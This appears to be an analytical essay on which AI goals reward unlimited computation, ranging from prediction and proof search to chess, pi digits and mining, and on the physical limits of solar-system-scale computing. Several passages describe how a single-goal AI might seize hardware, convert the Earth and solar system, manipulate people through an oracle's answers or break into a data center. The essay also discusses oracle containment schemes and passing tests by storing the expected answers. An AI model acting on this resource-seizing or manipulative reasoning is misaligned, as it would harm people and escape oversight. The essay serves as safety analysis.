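In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any sequence of symbols. His method, Solomonoff induction, considers every program whose output begins with the sequence so far. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so short programs count for much more than long ones. The probability of each possible next symbol is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it next. After 01010101, for example, the short program "keep printing 01" outweighs the longer programs that print 01010101 and then something else.

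The method works for any source whose probabilities a program can calculate. If the shortest such program has K bits, it contributes at least 2^−K to the total weight (up to a constant factor that depends on the programming language). The method therefore gives the data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true source gives them. Taking logarithms shows that the method's total loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by at most K × log 2, however long the sequence is. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total excess is at most about 693, which is less than 0.0007 per symbol over a million symbols.

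No computer can carry out the method exactly, because it would have to determine which programs will ever print another symbol. This is Turing's halting problem again. A computer can only approximate the weights by running more programs for longer. The estimate improves each time another program prints the right sequence, but the computer can't calculate how much weight is still missing. Running every program of up to n bits for t steps takes about 2^(n+1) × t steps, so each extra bit doubles the work, as it did in the brute-force search for proofs.

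An AI trying to approach this ideal could always use more computing power, and it could never establish that the remaining benefit was negligible. Still, even the ideal predictor removes only reducible loss. It would learn that the bent coin lands heads 70% of the time but could not predict the next toss any better than that.

### Chaos and missing measurements

Weather forecasts have a further limit, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1963. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical states of the atmosphere soon develop into different weather. If errors double every two days, a forecast stays useful for

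2 × log2(largest tolerable error / error at the start)

days, where log2 is the base-2 logarithm. Measurements good enough for a ten-day forecast would have to be twice as precise for a 12-day forecast, 32 times as precise for a 20-day forecast and about 1,000 times as precise for a 30-day forecast. Each extra day requires 1.4 times the precision.

More computing power lets a weather forecaster use a finer grid. Halving the distance between grid points in all three directions gives eight times as many points, and the program usually has to take time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. But the forecast also depends on measurements of the starting temperature, wind and humidity. If no instrument recorded a small storm over the ocean, a finer grid won't reveal it. The computer can run many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains. This gives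 accurate probabilities, which lowers the reducible loss, but the uncertainty caused by the missing measurements remains.

Even perfect measurements at ever smaller scales might not extend weather forecasts indefinitely. In 1969, Lorenz argued that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. In a standard model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest measured scale adds only about 63% as much time to the forecast as the halving before it, so infinitely many halvings would add less than three times as much time as the first. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

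An AI that wanted to forecast the weather as accurately as possible would therefore reach a point where more computers helped little, and it would start building instruments. This could be just as dangerous, since covering a planet with sensors also uses up its surface. The AI could also make the weather easier to predict, for example by removing the atmosphere. An AI working on the Riemann hypothesis has no similar option, because it can't change facts about prime numbers. Builders could avoid the danger of an AI changing what it predicts by scoring it only on things that are already fixed, such as a finished text.

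### An oracle that only answers questions

One proposal for making a powerful AI safe is to let it only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined such an "oracle" in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that it might be safer than an AI free to act but could still be dangerous.

Restricting an oracle's actions doesn't change its goal. If the goal is to answer as accurately as possible, the oracle benefits from more hardware and better data, like any other predictor. It can also influence the world through its answers. If asked how to cure a disease, it could recommend a research program that requires enormous computers, which it could then use for later questions. It could also encourage people to ask easier questions.

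The 2012 paper discusses precautions such as physically isolating the oracle and resetting it after every answer. A reset helps if the oracle's goal is to answer only the current question accurately, since computers built next year can't improve today's answer, but not if its goal is the accuracy of all future answers, including those it gives after a reset.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed a more precise arrangement in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A machine hides randomly chosen answers from everyone and scores them automatically once the true answers are known. The oracle gets no score for answers that people read, so it gains nothing by using an answer to manipulate them. This works only for questions whose answers eventually become known without the oracle's help. The oracle would still have a reason to obtain hardware before answering if it could do so by some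 other route, such as breaking into a nearby data center.

### Digits of pi

A predictor can gain at most its remaining reducible loss, but an AI that earns one point for every correct digit of pi has no such limit. The quadrillionth digit is worth as much to it as the tenth, even though digits that far out have no practical use. About 40 digits are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom.

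The digits also don't become much harder to calculate. Record attempts use a formula for pi that David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in the 1980s, in which each term adds about 14 correct digits. With fast multiplication methods, the total work grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. Ten times the hardware, including ten times the storage, therefore produces nearly ten times as many points.

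At the end of 2025, the record was 314 trillion digits of pi. The technology site StorageReview calculated them on a single server in about 110 days. The calculation used about 4,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what an average American home uses in five months, or one kilowatt-hour for every 73 billion digits or so. The result fills about 130 terabytes in its most compact form, and the intermediate steps need many times as much space.

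An AI that collects digits has no ceiling on its score, so it should accept far longer odds than a predictor. Suppose either could try to seize a trillion times its present hardware, but would score zero if it failed. The digit collector would end up with nearly a trillion times as many digits if it succeeded, so it should try even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Suppose the predictor has already removed half of the loss it could ever remove, and the new hardware would let it remove three quarters of the rest. It should try only if the chance of success is at least 57%.

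## What the matter and energy of the solar system would buy

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware of the largest AI data center in November 2026, an Anthropic and Amazon site called New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. In September the largest was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10^17 times either figure. A computer that used all of it at Colossus 2's efficiency would do in one second what Colossus 2 does in about 13 billion years.

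The AI would also need material. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimated that the solar system contains about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, or 28 times the mass of the Earth. A rack of current AI servers weighs a little over a tonne and draws more than 100 kilowatts, which is about 0.01 kilograms per watt. At that ratio, servers using the Sun's entire output would have about two thirds of the Earth's mass, not counting solar collectors and radiators.

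### Two limits set by physics

Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing information takes energy. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes 0 whatever it was before, and the lost information has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

k × T × log 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a working paper in which Laughlin and Adams used the limit to look ahead on Earth. If computing keeps growing at its current rate, they calculated, it will need more power than the planet receives in about a century.

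Today's AI chips use a little less than a trillionth of a joule for one operation on 16-bit numbers. That is over 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, but each operation erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, engineers could still make chips about 200,000 times more efficient at that temperature.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits, and no law fixes how many a calculation must erase. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly. The computer saves every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backward to clear its memory. In practice some erasure remains, because correcting an error means discarding the record of it.

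The other limit is on speed. Seth Lloyd of MIT derived it in 2000 in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the energy in one kilogram of matter went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components slows each one but leaves the total rate unchanged. In one liter, the same kilogram could store about 10^31 bits.

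Lloyd's bound follows from well-established physics, but nobody has a design that approaches it. The kilogram would have to become radiation at roughly 600 million degrees, and the operator would need complete control over it. Lloyd warned that engineers may never reach these limits. Ordinary computers fall far short because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit reliably.

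### Computers around a star

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilization might surround its star with enough material to capture all its light. Most later designs for such a "Dyson sphere" are swarms of separate satellites, since a solid shell would be unstable. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated the most computing that one could do if every operation erased a bit at Landauer's limit:

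rate = 4/3 × L / (k × T_s × log 2) × (√(R/R_s) − 1).

Here L is the star's output, T_s its surface temperature, R_s its radius and R the radius of the sphere. For a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. If the collectors were ordinary heat engines, which lose some energy because heat takes time to flow, the rate would fall by about a fifth.

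A larger sphere has more surface to radiate from, so it runs cooler and each erasure takes less energy. But a sphere at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 10,000 times the area of one at the Earth's distance and compute only about 11 times as fast. Wright concluded that a builder with limited material should generally make the sphere small and hot. He also found little or no advantage in a "Matrioshka brain", Robert Bradbury's proposal for nested spheres that each run on the waste heat of the one inside. Total computation depends on how much entropy the outermost surface can radiate, which extra shells inside it don't change.

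Other estimates are rougher. In Sandberg's 1999 sketch, a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun performs 7.9 × 10^45 erasures per second. He assumed that the swarm converts 30% of sunlight into usable power, but the power figure he used is only about 8% of the Sun's output, so his assumptions imply a result nearly four times as high. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post, gives 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second, assuming that the computer runs at the temperature of empty space, about 3 degrees above absolute zero. But a sphere radiating the Sun's whole output at that temperature would have to be at least 17,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017), in *Matrioshka Brain*, estimated that the structure would have 9 × 10^18 times the power of the fastest supercomputer of the day, and concluded that building it would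 take more resources than were available.

Wright's formula follows from thermodynamics, but the machines are all engineering sketches. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), almost nobody has worked out how hard a Dyson sphere would be to build, even with millions of capable AI workers. The essay cites one related attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that robots could double in size within weeks. Going from New Carlisle's power use to the Sun's entire output would take about 58 doublings. That would take four and a half years at four weeks per doubling, or 34 years at seven months per doubling, which is how quickly Epoch AI finds the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled since August 2024. Nobody knows whether either pace could continue in space, where humanity has so far put about a tenth of a square kilometer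 of solar panels.

### Seven characters of proof

The work of a brute-force search for a proof doubles with each extra bit of proof length. The factor of 4 × 10^17 is about 2^58, so in the same time the converted solar system could search proofs 58 bits longer, or about seven characters. A 200,000-fold gain in efficiency would add two more characters. Sandberg's estimate and the forum post differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, which changes the searchable length by less than one and a half characters.

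Even computers at the limits of physics would not make the method work. If every kilogram in the solar system, including the Sun, ran at Lloyd's limit for ten billion years and tested one string per operation, the search would get through all the strings of up to about 41 characters. Bostrom's deliberately low estimate of the computation possible with all the stars a civilization could reach is 10^85 operations, enough for about 35 characters (discussed under *How big is the cosmic endowment?*).

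A guided search can benefit far more. In the earlier example of a 100-step proof, a guide that picks the right move half the time needs about 10^30 attempts. A data center making a billion attempts per second would take about 40 trillion years, while the Sun-powered computer would take less than an hour. The extra hardware is decisive for problems in this range, but it is unnecessary for one that the data center could solve in a week and inadequate for one that needs 10^100 attempts.

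### An eighth of the loss

The gain in prediction would be large on any problem. If reducible loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, then 4 × 10^17 times the computing would leave about 13% of it. Adding the 200,000-fold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 7%. With an exponent of −0.15, which assumes that training text grows along with the model, about 0.2% would remain, but the AI would need something like a billion times as much text. All these figures are extrapolated far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the scaling law.

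An AI with a single goal would convert the solar system for a much smaller gain than this. Suppose it can only search by brute force and considers every proof length up to a million bits equally likely. Searching proofs up to 58 bits longer then raises its chance of success by about 0.006 percentage points. No government would give up a planet for that, but an AI that values only the proof would do so for any increase, because it loses nothing it values.

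The gain from the last piece of the solar system is smaller still. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. If a predictor already had the rest, taking the Earth's share too could reduce its remaining loss by only about two parts in a hundred billion. If it valued an intact Earth as much as removing a billionth of its original loss, it would leave the Earth its sunlight. But an AI starts on Earth, and the first factories and power plants it builds there could speed up everything that follows. It might therefore do most of its damage early, when the Earth's resources are most useful to it.

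### Heat, delay and work that cannot be divided

A compact computer the size of a planet would overheat, because the heat it produces grows with its volume while the heat it can radiate grows only with its surface area. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates how large a solid sphere can be if it cools only from its surface and stays just below 3,600 kelvin, the essay's estimate of the temperature at which ordinary matter would melt. The radius can be at most 29 centimeters if each cubic centimeter produces 100 watts, and about two kilometers if the sphere produces only as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain.

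Running more slowly allows a computer to be much larger and to do more computing in total. In one type of circuit that the essay considers, reducing the speed to 3% reduces the heat to a thousandth. The largest sphere then grows from 470 meters in radius to 470 kilometers. It does about 30 million times as much computing with a billion times as much material. Waste heat can therefore give an AI a reason to take more matter even when it has all the energy it wants.

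A swarm of thin satellites gets rid of heat easily, but its parts are far apart. In Sandberg's swarm, a signal takes 660 seconds on average to travel from one computer to another. A component that takes a trillionth of a second per step would complete 6.6 × 10^14 steps in that time. A signal crosses a human brain, by comparison, in roughly the time a neuron takes to fire and recover.

Delays hardly affect a brute-force search. Each computer can test its own range of strings and send a message only if it finds a proof. Training a predictor is harder to spread out, because each update starts from the result of the last. If each of a million updates had to wait for a signal to travel the average distance across the swarm, the signals alone would take 21 years. The AI could shorten this wait by training in a smaller region, but then it could not apply all its hardware to the same predictor.

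Some work also has to happen in order, however close together the computers are. If one millionth of a task consists of steps that each need the previous result, extra computers can never make the task more than a million times as fast. Lloyd's bound would allow those steps to run faster if more energy went into fewer components, but these would produce more heat in a smaller space. If a proof is a long chain of lemmas, and nobody can state the next lemma before proving the previous one, most of a solar system of computers might not speed it up.

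### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather resources and then wait. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, 2.7 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero, and a joule will then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures. At that temperature, the energy in the Earth's mass would allow more computation than the energy in the observable universe would today.

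The full gain would be slow to collect. Near the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate the heat from one erased bit. In a more practical version, the civilization stops waiting after about 270 billion years, when the temperature is a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. Below that temperature, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. The gain is then a factor of about 300 million.

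Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the argument overlooks other places to put the entropy. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure of bits and deposit the entropy in the colder body, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space. The universe is full of bodies out of equilibrium with each other, so a civilization can use them now without losing anything later.

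According to Bennett and his co-authors, waiting helps only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up these differences. They also found a reason to seize even cold, inert matter. A civilization could build containers from it, trap some of the cold background radiation inside, and run an engine between its own warmer matter and the trapped radiation, which would absorb the entropy. This reply seems right for a civilization that keeps its entropy in matter and radiation it controls. A civilization whose computers radiate their heat into open space does give up some later computation, though any sunlight it doesn't capture is lost as well.

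In both arguments the AI takes control of matter first, and they differ only on when to use it, so neither would make it leave the planets alone. Waiting would also help a brute-force search very little, since even the full factor of 10^30 in computation would add only about 100 bits, or 12 characters, to the length of the strings it could search. A predictor would gain more, because it could remove about 97% of its remaining reducible loss. But it would have to survive the wait, and with even a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed each year, it would almost certainly not last 1.4 trillion years.

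## Which real tasks are capped and which are not

With a solar system of computers, a brute-force search could cover proofs only a few characters longer, but a predictor could remove most of its reducible loss. To judge how much another task would gain from more computation, it helps to ask whether its score has a maximum, whether anyone can recognize when the work has reached it, how fast the returns fall, and whether the task itself penalizes the use of resources.

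### Sorting tasks by four questions

A goal with a maximum score isn't always capped, because the agent may approach the maximum forever without reaching it, as a predictor does. But a maximum does affect competition between developers. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) proved that on any score with an upper limit, the gap between a developer on a small budget and one whose spending keeps growing eventually shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that both developers' computing grows exponentially and that more computing never lowers the score.

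Suppose two developers each start with one unit of computing, C, which doubles every year for one and grows tenfold every year for the other. If the score is 1 − 1/C, the gap between their scores after ten years is less than 0.001. If the score is log C, which has no limit, the gap widens by about 1.6 every year. The borderline case is a score of log(log C), where the gap stays at about 1.2.

An AI that loses nothing by adding computers will stop adding them only if it can reach a maximum and recognize that it has done so. How quickly returns diminish matters mainly to an agent with other interests.

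Some tasks also penalize the agent for the resources it uses. In timed chess, a player who runs out of time loses, so every second spent on one move is unavailable for the next. According to the chess site Lichess, Russek and colleagues examined 12.5 million of the site's games in a 2025 study and concluded that players' thinking time reflects the value of the computation, roughly as it should under the theory of metareasoning.

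| Task | Is there a maximum? | Can anyone recognize it? | Returns to more computation | Does the task charge for resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | Yes | Yes, in one pass | None after sorting | No |
| Pass a fixed set of tests | Yes | Yes, by running them | None after the last pass | No |
| Never lose at checkers | Yes | Yes, since 2007 | None | No |
| Play perfect chess | Yes | Not with present hardware | Falling, but still positive | Only in timed games |
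| Prove a given theorem | Yes, if a proof exists | Yes, with a proof assistant | Unknown in advance | No |
| Lower the matrix multiplication exponent | Yes, 9/4 | Yes, since November 2026 | None | No |
| Find an elliptic curve of record rank | Unknown | Only with a new theorem | Occasional jumps | No |
| Predict text | Yes, but out of reach | No | Slow and steady | No |
| Calculate digits of pi | No | There is none | Nearly proportional | No |
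| Mine bitcoin | Yes, the whole reward | Yes | Falling as the miner's share grows | Yes, through electricity bills |
| Trade faster than rivals | Yes, for each opportunity | Usually | Large on overtaking a rival, otherwise small | Yes, costs reduce profit |
| Answer benchmark questions | Yes, 100% | Yes, with an answer key | Falling as only hard questions remain | Sometimes |
| Find the best possible drug | Probably | No | Slow | Only if the request sets a budget |

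### Sorting, software tests and checkers

Sorting a list is about as safe as a task can be, because a larger computer can improve almost nothing. Any method that works by comparing pairs of items needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons to guarantee sorting a million items, because it has to tell apart every possible starting order. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than about 19 million. A laptop can do this in under a second and confirm the order by comparing each item with its neighbor.

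Software that only has to pass a fixed set of tests is capped in the same way. If there are 200 tests, the agent has finished when all 200 pass. But a program can get the maximum score by storing the 200 expected answers, even though it is useless as software.

Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, which it can be at most 100% of the time. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate. If a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the longest task that succeeds with probability q has

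n = log(q) / log(1 − ε)

steps. With one error per hundred steps, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With one error per thousand, it can manage about 690. For the second engineer this is a tenfold improvement, but the first, if each check covers ten steps, sees the success rate rise only from 90% to 99%. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training computation. A tenfold reduction would then take about three million times as much, which only the second engineer might find worthwhile.

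Checkers shows that a game can stop rewarding computation altogether. In *Checkers is solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, dozens of computers had worked on it for 18 years.

The team did not have to examine every position, because proving that a player can avoid losing requires considering every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each. History of Information reports that the proof took about 10^14 calculations, one for every five million possible positions, and relied on a database of 39 trillion endgame positions. A program that follows the proof never loses from the standard starting position, and more hardware can't improve on that. More hardware could still help with the different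 goal of winning more often against people who make mistakes.

### Chess and the missing table

Chess is also finite, with about 5 × 10^44 legal positions by John Tromp's estimate. A program could in principle work backward from every checkmate and list the result of perfect play from each position, but nobody could store such a table. In the version of the thought experiment that Drexler remembered hearing from Minsky, the machine's goal was to play perfect chess, and a planet of hardware might be enough for that. The Earth contains about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, or more than 250,000 for each position. A computer built as a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, running at the thermodynamic limit, could process every position in about an hour if it erased a million bits for each, although moving the data would take much longer.

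Perfect chess is therefore a capped goal that no one on Earth can reach, but that a machine using a whole planet for computation perhaps could. This makes it a more dangerous request than a brute-force search for a long proof, where that much extra computation would hardly change the outcome.

With ordinary hardware, chess programs just keep improving. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players. A player rated d points above the opponent should score on average

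1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. For the board game Go, the figure was 246 per tenfold increase. Newer programs also had better methods, which may explain some of these gains.

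A cleaner test gives one copy of a program more time than another. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the project that develops the chess program Stockfish, records that an older version gained 218 points from eight times the thinking time, again about 73 per doubling. Running eight processing threads in parallel for the original time gained slightly less, 179 points, because chess analysis doesn't divide perfectly among threads.

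Stronger chess programs gain less from extra thinking time. In 2021, *time odds matches* pitted Stockfish 14 against itself, starting at an average of one second per move. Four successive doublings of one side's time gained it 38, 35, 15 and 24 rating points, though the rise at the end may be chance. Fruit 2.1, a program rated about 1,000 points lower, gained 121, 114, 124 and 112. Draws made up 84% of Stockfish's games at the first doubling and 89% at the fourth, leaving few decisive games in which extra thought could matter.

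The size of the gain also depends on the starting positions the testers choose. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 when games began from lopsided positions, but only 72 points stronger from more ordinary openings. Both engines had equal time, a little over a minute per side. Lopsided openings produce fewer draws, which makes differences in strength easier to see.

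This dependence has misled people about where improvement in chess will end. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Laskos predicted in 2017 that doubling the time would stop helping at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. By 2020 a program had reached about 3,700 on one rating list, and Laskos withdrew the general claim. He pointed out that a perfect player need not top a rating list. A program that consulted a complete table would never make a losing move in a drawn position, but it might choose dull drawing moves while a fallible rival set traps and won more games. Playing perfectly and getting the highest rating are therefore different goals, and only the first has a known end. Programs are still improving, and the developers of Stockfish reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17.

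Programs can reach the limit of performance in smaller games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game without draws in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, then leveled off at perfect play. Adding one to the board's width multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern continued, the 4 × 10^17-fold increase available from the Sun would extend perfect play by about 20 sizes, from 9×9 to 29×29. This extrapolates far beyond the boards Jones tested, but it suggests that as Hex boards get larger, the computation needed for perfect play grows much faster than hardware can.

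### Searches that a theorem can close

Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the search for faster ways to multiply matrices had an end. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the schoolbook method multiplies two matrices with n rows and n columns in about n^3 operations. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that about n^2.81 are enough. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that such methods can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries.

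Progress was slow, and some improvements were tiny. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the best bound on the exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286. If constant factors stayed the same, this would save about 0.014% of the operations needed to multiply matrices with a million rows. An AI that only wanted a lower exponent would still have counted this as progress.

The search for the exponent of matrix multiplication has ended, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. Human researchers soon found their own proofs and extended the result to other kinds of numbers. Shpilka (2026) wrote out a method in full in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI released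 a proof that no method can do better, with the value of the exponent formalized in Lean.

The second proof works by contradiction. A method with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until a network was smaller than another theorem allows. So no such method exists. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. An AI that shared this belief could have used any amount of hardware to search for a method with an exponent between 2 and 9/4 without finding one.

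Only the exponent is settled. For 4×4 matrices, the new theorem guarantees that every method needs at least 12 multiplications or divisions, whereas Strassen's method, applied twice, uses 49. There is still room to reduce the number of multiplications at a particular size, or to write a faster program for a particular chip.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank has not had its closing theorem. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation of the form

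y^2 = x^3 + ax + b,

where a and b are fixed numbers that satisfy a minor condition. The points of interest are those at which both x and y are fractions. From some of these points one can construct others by drawing lines through them and reflecting. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce infinitely many others and, together with a finite set of exceptional points, all the fractions on the curve.

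Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record moved to 29 only in 2024. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* recounts that Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell then used Anthropic's model Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that the record had reached at least 32. Samuel Li, an engineer in the search, estimated that he and others had examined about 10^19 curves. Three of them had a rank of at least 32.

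Anyone can check a new record. Andrej Dujella's page *Rank >= 32* lists 32 points on one of these curves, whose smaller coefficient has 71 digits. A computer can confirm that each point satisfies the equation and that none can be derived from the others. This doesn't rule out a 33rd such point, so mathematicians write that the rank is "at least" 32.

No one knows whether ranks have a limit. Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen and colleagues have given a statistical argument that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, which would mean that some curve has the highest rank. The thousands of curves of rank 30 or more are consistent with this, because there could still be finitely many in total. If the argument is right, the goal has a maximum, but an AI that found a curve of the highest rank could not tell that it had done so without a theorem ruling out higher ranks. If ranks have no limit,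 there is always a curve of higher rank to find.

More hardware might not raise the record rank by much. Suppose each further rank required searching a thousand times as many curves, a guess loosely based on thousands of curves having been found at rank 30 or 31 and three at rank 32. The Sun-powered computer would then raise the record by about five. New ideas could raise it far more. All the recent records use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Li has since found several other surfaces that work. Lewis Combes, a co-discoverer of one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta Magazine that he had half expected some unpublished general method to produce a new record every week, but that no such method seems to exist.

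### Mining and other races

Some tasks have a maximum score but get harder while the agent works on them. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the oil company BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, but that the depletion of easy wells lowered it by 14 points a year. At that pace, BP would have to double its computing power every year to keep the same success rate.

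In a competition, rivals make the task harder. Bitcoin mining is a pure example. Computers race to find a number that, when combined with a batch of transactions and put through a fixed scrambling function, gives a result below a target. Nobody knows a method much better than guessing. The winner receives newly created coins (3.125 since April 2024) plus fees. Every 2,016 batches, the network resets the target so that a winner appears about every ten minutes. If everyone doubles their machines, the target becomes twice as hard to hit and the number of coins stays the same.

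A miner with x machines, whose rivals have y, expects a share x / (x + y) of the total reward R. If each machine costs c to run, the miner's profit is

R × x / (x + y) − c × x.

Suppose R is 100 and c is 1. Two equal miners who each choose the best x, given what the other does, will run 25 machines each and together spend half the reward. Ten miners will run nine each and together spend 90% of it. In general, n equal miners spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of the reward. They would all be richer if everyone ran one machine, but any one of them could then gain by adding a few. If more efficient machines cut c by half, each miner runs twice as many, so total spending stays the same and no energy is saved.

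The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly half a percent of the world's consumption. That is an average of nearly 16 gigawatts, or 15 times what the computing hardware at New Carlisle can draw. The reward limits how much electricity miners can buy. They earn about 450 new coins a day, worth about $16 billion a year at $100,000 each. Even if they spent it all on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, they could buy only about 330 terawatt-hours a year.

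Mining is therefore self-limiting as long as miners have to buy their power. An AI that wanted only bitcoins and had its own power stations would not face this limit, because using more electricity would not reduce its stock of coins. It would keep adding machines to increase its share from 99% to 99.9% and beyond, even though the total number of coins is capped at 21 million.

High-speed traders compete in a similar way. When the price of a stock index moves on one exchange, whoever reacts first can profit from the outdated price on another. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) found that such opportunities in one pair of American securities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, so faster computers mainly changed who received it. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold auctions at short,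 regular intervals instead of trading continuously. Being a microsecond faster would then rarely help a trader, so traders would have little reason to buy more speed.

The race to build better AI models combines both kinds of reward. A better model can do work that no model did before, so the total benefit isn't fixed as it is in mining. But part of the reward depends on rank. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The leading model wins the contract even if its advantage shrinks toward zero, so a score with a maximum can still justify unlimited spending. The pressure to spend is weaker where customers only need good enough performance. A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants only that has no reason to pay for a data center.

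Binder (2026) observed in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a theorem stays proved once someone has proved it, whereas a Go player has to keep beating new opponents. An AI trying to prove a theorem therefore has reason to worry about how much hardware other mathematicians are using only if it wants to be first.

### Accuracy and thinking time

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so developers can give it more computation by letting it write more. They measure this computation in output tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word. Accuracy usually rises with the number of output tokens, but it cannot exceed 100%.

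Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested a simple way to make a model think longer. Whenever the model was about to stop, they replaced its stop signal with the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. On a 30-question mathematics competition, its score rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two questions. The gains flattened out after about six interruptions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. This shows that one method can stop producing gains, but the model was small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how much the best models of 2026 could gain from longer thinking.

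Developers can also let a model try the same question many times and keep any correct answer. Fogelson and colleagues report that the chance of at least one success in k attempts often follows

log(chance of success) = a × k^b,

where a and b are negative constants. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt and b is −0.5. It then succeeds 45% of the time with four attempts, 85% with 100 and 98% with 10,000.

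The curve rises so slowly because questions differ in difficulty. If the model had a one-in-ten chance on every question, 44 attempts at each would solve 99% of them. But on a typical test it solves some questions nearly every time and others once in a million attempts, so soon only the hard ones are left. The method also needs a way to pick out the correct answer. A proof assistant does this for proofs, but for most other questions the model would have to choose an answer without a reliable check.

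Extra thinking helps less on long tasks than one might expect from these curves. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has no upper limit, but Fogelson and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis by Toby Ord, report sharply diminishing returns when a model spends more computation on each task. Over the longer term, better training has extended the horizon exponentially.

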